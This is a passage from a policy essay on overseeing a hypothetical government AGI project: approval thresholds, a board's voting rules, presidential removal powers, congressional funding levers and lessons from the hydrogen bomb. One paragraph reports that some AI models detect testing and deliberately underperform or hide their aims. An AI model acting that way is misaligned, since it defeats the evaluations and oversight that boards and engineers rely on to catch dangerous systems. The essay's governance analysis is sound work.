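Deciding which models need approval is harder. It is fairly easy to prove in court that a model crossed a threshold based on computing power, but engineers who find better methods can build a more capable model without crossing it. A threshold based on what a model can do is closer to the danger, but the project would run most of the tests and could dispute the results. Hastings-Woodhouse would combine regular deadlines with both kinds of threshold for reports to the project's leaders. A board could also use both thresholds and require approval for any model that crossed either one.

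### Withholding information

The president could also leave all five members in office and withdraw the clearances of the three who refused. Courts would probably not review the reasons. If the law let the project proceed unless enough members objected, this might silence the objectors by keeping them out of secret meetings. It would gain the president nothing under a rule requiring four votes in favour, because members who cannot read a safety case have good reason not to approve it.

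Misleading information is a greater threat to such a board, because it can lead members to approve what they would otherwise refuse. British judges approved MI5's warrants without knowing how the agency stored the data. An AGI board would need its own staff to run tests and inspect records. Even honest officials might give the board false assurances, because some models, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, can detect when they are being tested and may deliberately perform badly or hide their aims.

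The board would also struggle to check the claim that a rival was ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an office, independent of the engineers building AGI, to track other countries' progress. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed some of the risks they had taken on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress.

A rival's lead might justify taking a larger risk with the new model, though it would not make the model any safer. An elected president has a better claim than a board of engineers to make that judgement. Congress could promise a quick vote, in closed session if necessary, whenever the president asked it to overrule the board. The president would then have a lawful way to proceed if the danger was real, but would have to show the evidence to legislators who could refuse the request.

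### What Congress can still do

Congress kept several tools after *Slaughter*. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, so rules on quorums and supermajorities may survive even though removal protection did not.

The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies* proposes that some commissions have a quorum only while members of both parties are in office. A president could still dismiss everyone from the other party, but the commission could not act until the Senate confirmed replacements. A reader replied that this might suit Trump, since he seemed content for the Federal Election Commission to be unable to act.

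The objection is sound for a regulator, because companies gain freedom when the regulator stops working, but it does not apply to a board whose consent the project needs, because the project stops too. Bednar and Phillips suggest that a quorum could also require members with particular qualifications. Their rule would check whether those seats were filled, not who attended, so that one member could not block a vote by staying away.

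Under these rules, a Senate that refused to confirm anyone or a president who neglected to nominate anyone could stop the project for reasons unrelated to safety. If a rival really was ahead, the country could lose months to a political quarrel.

Congress could also bar the project from spending money on training or running a model that the board had not approved. The restriction would work best on new data centres and large training runs, which need new money, and less well in the example, where the government would already have paid for the computers and the model. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has withheld can face criminal charges, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to bring them.

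The annual defence bill is an obvious place for such conditions, because a president cannot veto one clause without rejecting the whole bill. Congress used one to create the safety board for nuclear weapons plants. Apollo Research (2025), which studies the risks of advanced AI, identified seven provisions in the 2026 bill that dealt directly with AI security.

Congress has more leverage before a project starts, when the president may need Congress to pay for it and Congress can insist on a board in return. Afterwards, the president can veto a bill that creates one. The Bulwark recommends the same kind of bargain over a bill on cryptocurrency markets. It urges senators not to give two commissions new powers unless the bill also requires the commissions to have members from both parties. If a president could start an AGI project with existing money and powers, Congress would lose much of this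 leverage.

A power to report to Congress is legally safer than a veto, because *Slaughter* left room for independent bodies that only investigate and inform. Congress could therefore add a separate team of inspectors, perhaps protected from dismissal, to report to members with access to the project's secrets.

Secret briefings have often been a weak check. After one in 2003 on the NSA's warrantless surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. A report on an AGI project would be much more useful if members of Congress could discuss it with expert staff and then refuse to fund the project for another year.

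### How AGI differs from the hydrogen bomb

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb almost three years after Truman's decision, which gave advisers time to study the question again. AI may move much faster. *Radical Optionality* points out that current systems write code for the next generation, and better systems could speed up the work further. The paper adds that institutions have often failed to grasp exponential trends until too late, citing epidemiologists who played down Covid-19 in early 2020.

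Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it. She wants the project to set a firm limit on how much its models may speed up the work. Without a limit, a part-time board could be voting on a safety case for a model the engineers had already replaced.

Replacing the three objectors might take six months or so, and speed also makes that delay matter more. The delay could prevent an irreversible accident if the objectors were right, or leave the country unable to catch up if the president was right about the rival. Courts would help either side less, since a case that took as long as *Slaughter* could outlast the dispute.

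Expertise is also distributed differently than in 1949, when most Americans who understood bomb design worked for the government or advised it. Private companies now employ most of the people who build advanced AI. A government project would recruit many of them, leaving the board to look for members at CAISI and small independent groups such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Board members might also hope for a company job later, so Rasser's rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods would be useful too.

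Experts also disagree more about the dangers of AI than nuclear engineers do about reactors. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A president could therefore replace the three objectors with well-qualified people who sincerely believed the model was safe. The Senate would find it hard to tell such nominees from people chosen only for their willingness to approve it.

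Private expertise could help oversight because researchers at companies outside the project might find the same danger in their own models and warn the public. In 1949, by contrast, secrecy rules bound almost everyone who understood the hydrogen bomb.

AI could also replace the staff who might object. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any engineer who sees an imminent danger stop a training run at once, though a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. That safeguard works only while enough engineers are following the work closely. If a new model takes over their jobs, fewer people will be able to notice a violation or refuse an order.

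The vote in the example matters more than a vote on one bomb test would, because if the board approves internal use, it could lose some of the people it relies on for warnings about the next model. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the project to keep a minimum number of engineers with the power to halt it. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the board to approve firm limits on how much authority the project hands over to AI.

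### What each view predicts

People who think the president should decide security questions would expect the three members to lose, and would welcome it. They would expect the president to have intelligence that the board lacked, and Congress to change the law if the board kept refusing. Most of the public supported Truman's decision in 1950, and a warning that a rival was close to AGI might be just as persuasive. But the case for letting the president decide would be much weaker if declassified files later showed that the rival had been far behind.

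Those who want Congress to bind the president would expect the four-vote requirement to make the dispute public. Some presidents would then give up, as Roosevelt did when Ickes would not approve the sale of helium. Others would dismiss the objectors but then have to defend the new nominees before the Senate. If a president used the model anyway and someone with standing sued, supporters of this view would expect a court to enforce the statute.

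People who doubt that legal independence can survive security pressure would expect officials to avoid such a vote. The president could appoint agreeable members, or officials could describe the model so that the board had nothing to decide. These skeptics would rely more on a congressional committee that controlled the money, or on engineers who refused to run the model. A strict voting rule is a good answer to their doubts about dismissals, but it cannot help if the board never hears about a model.
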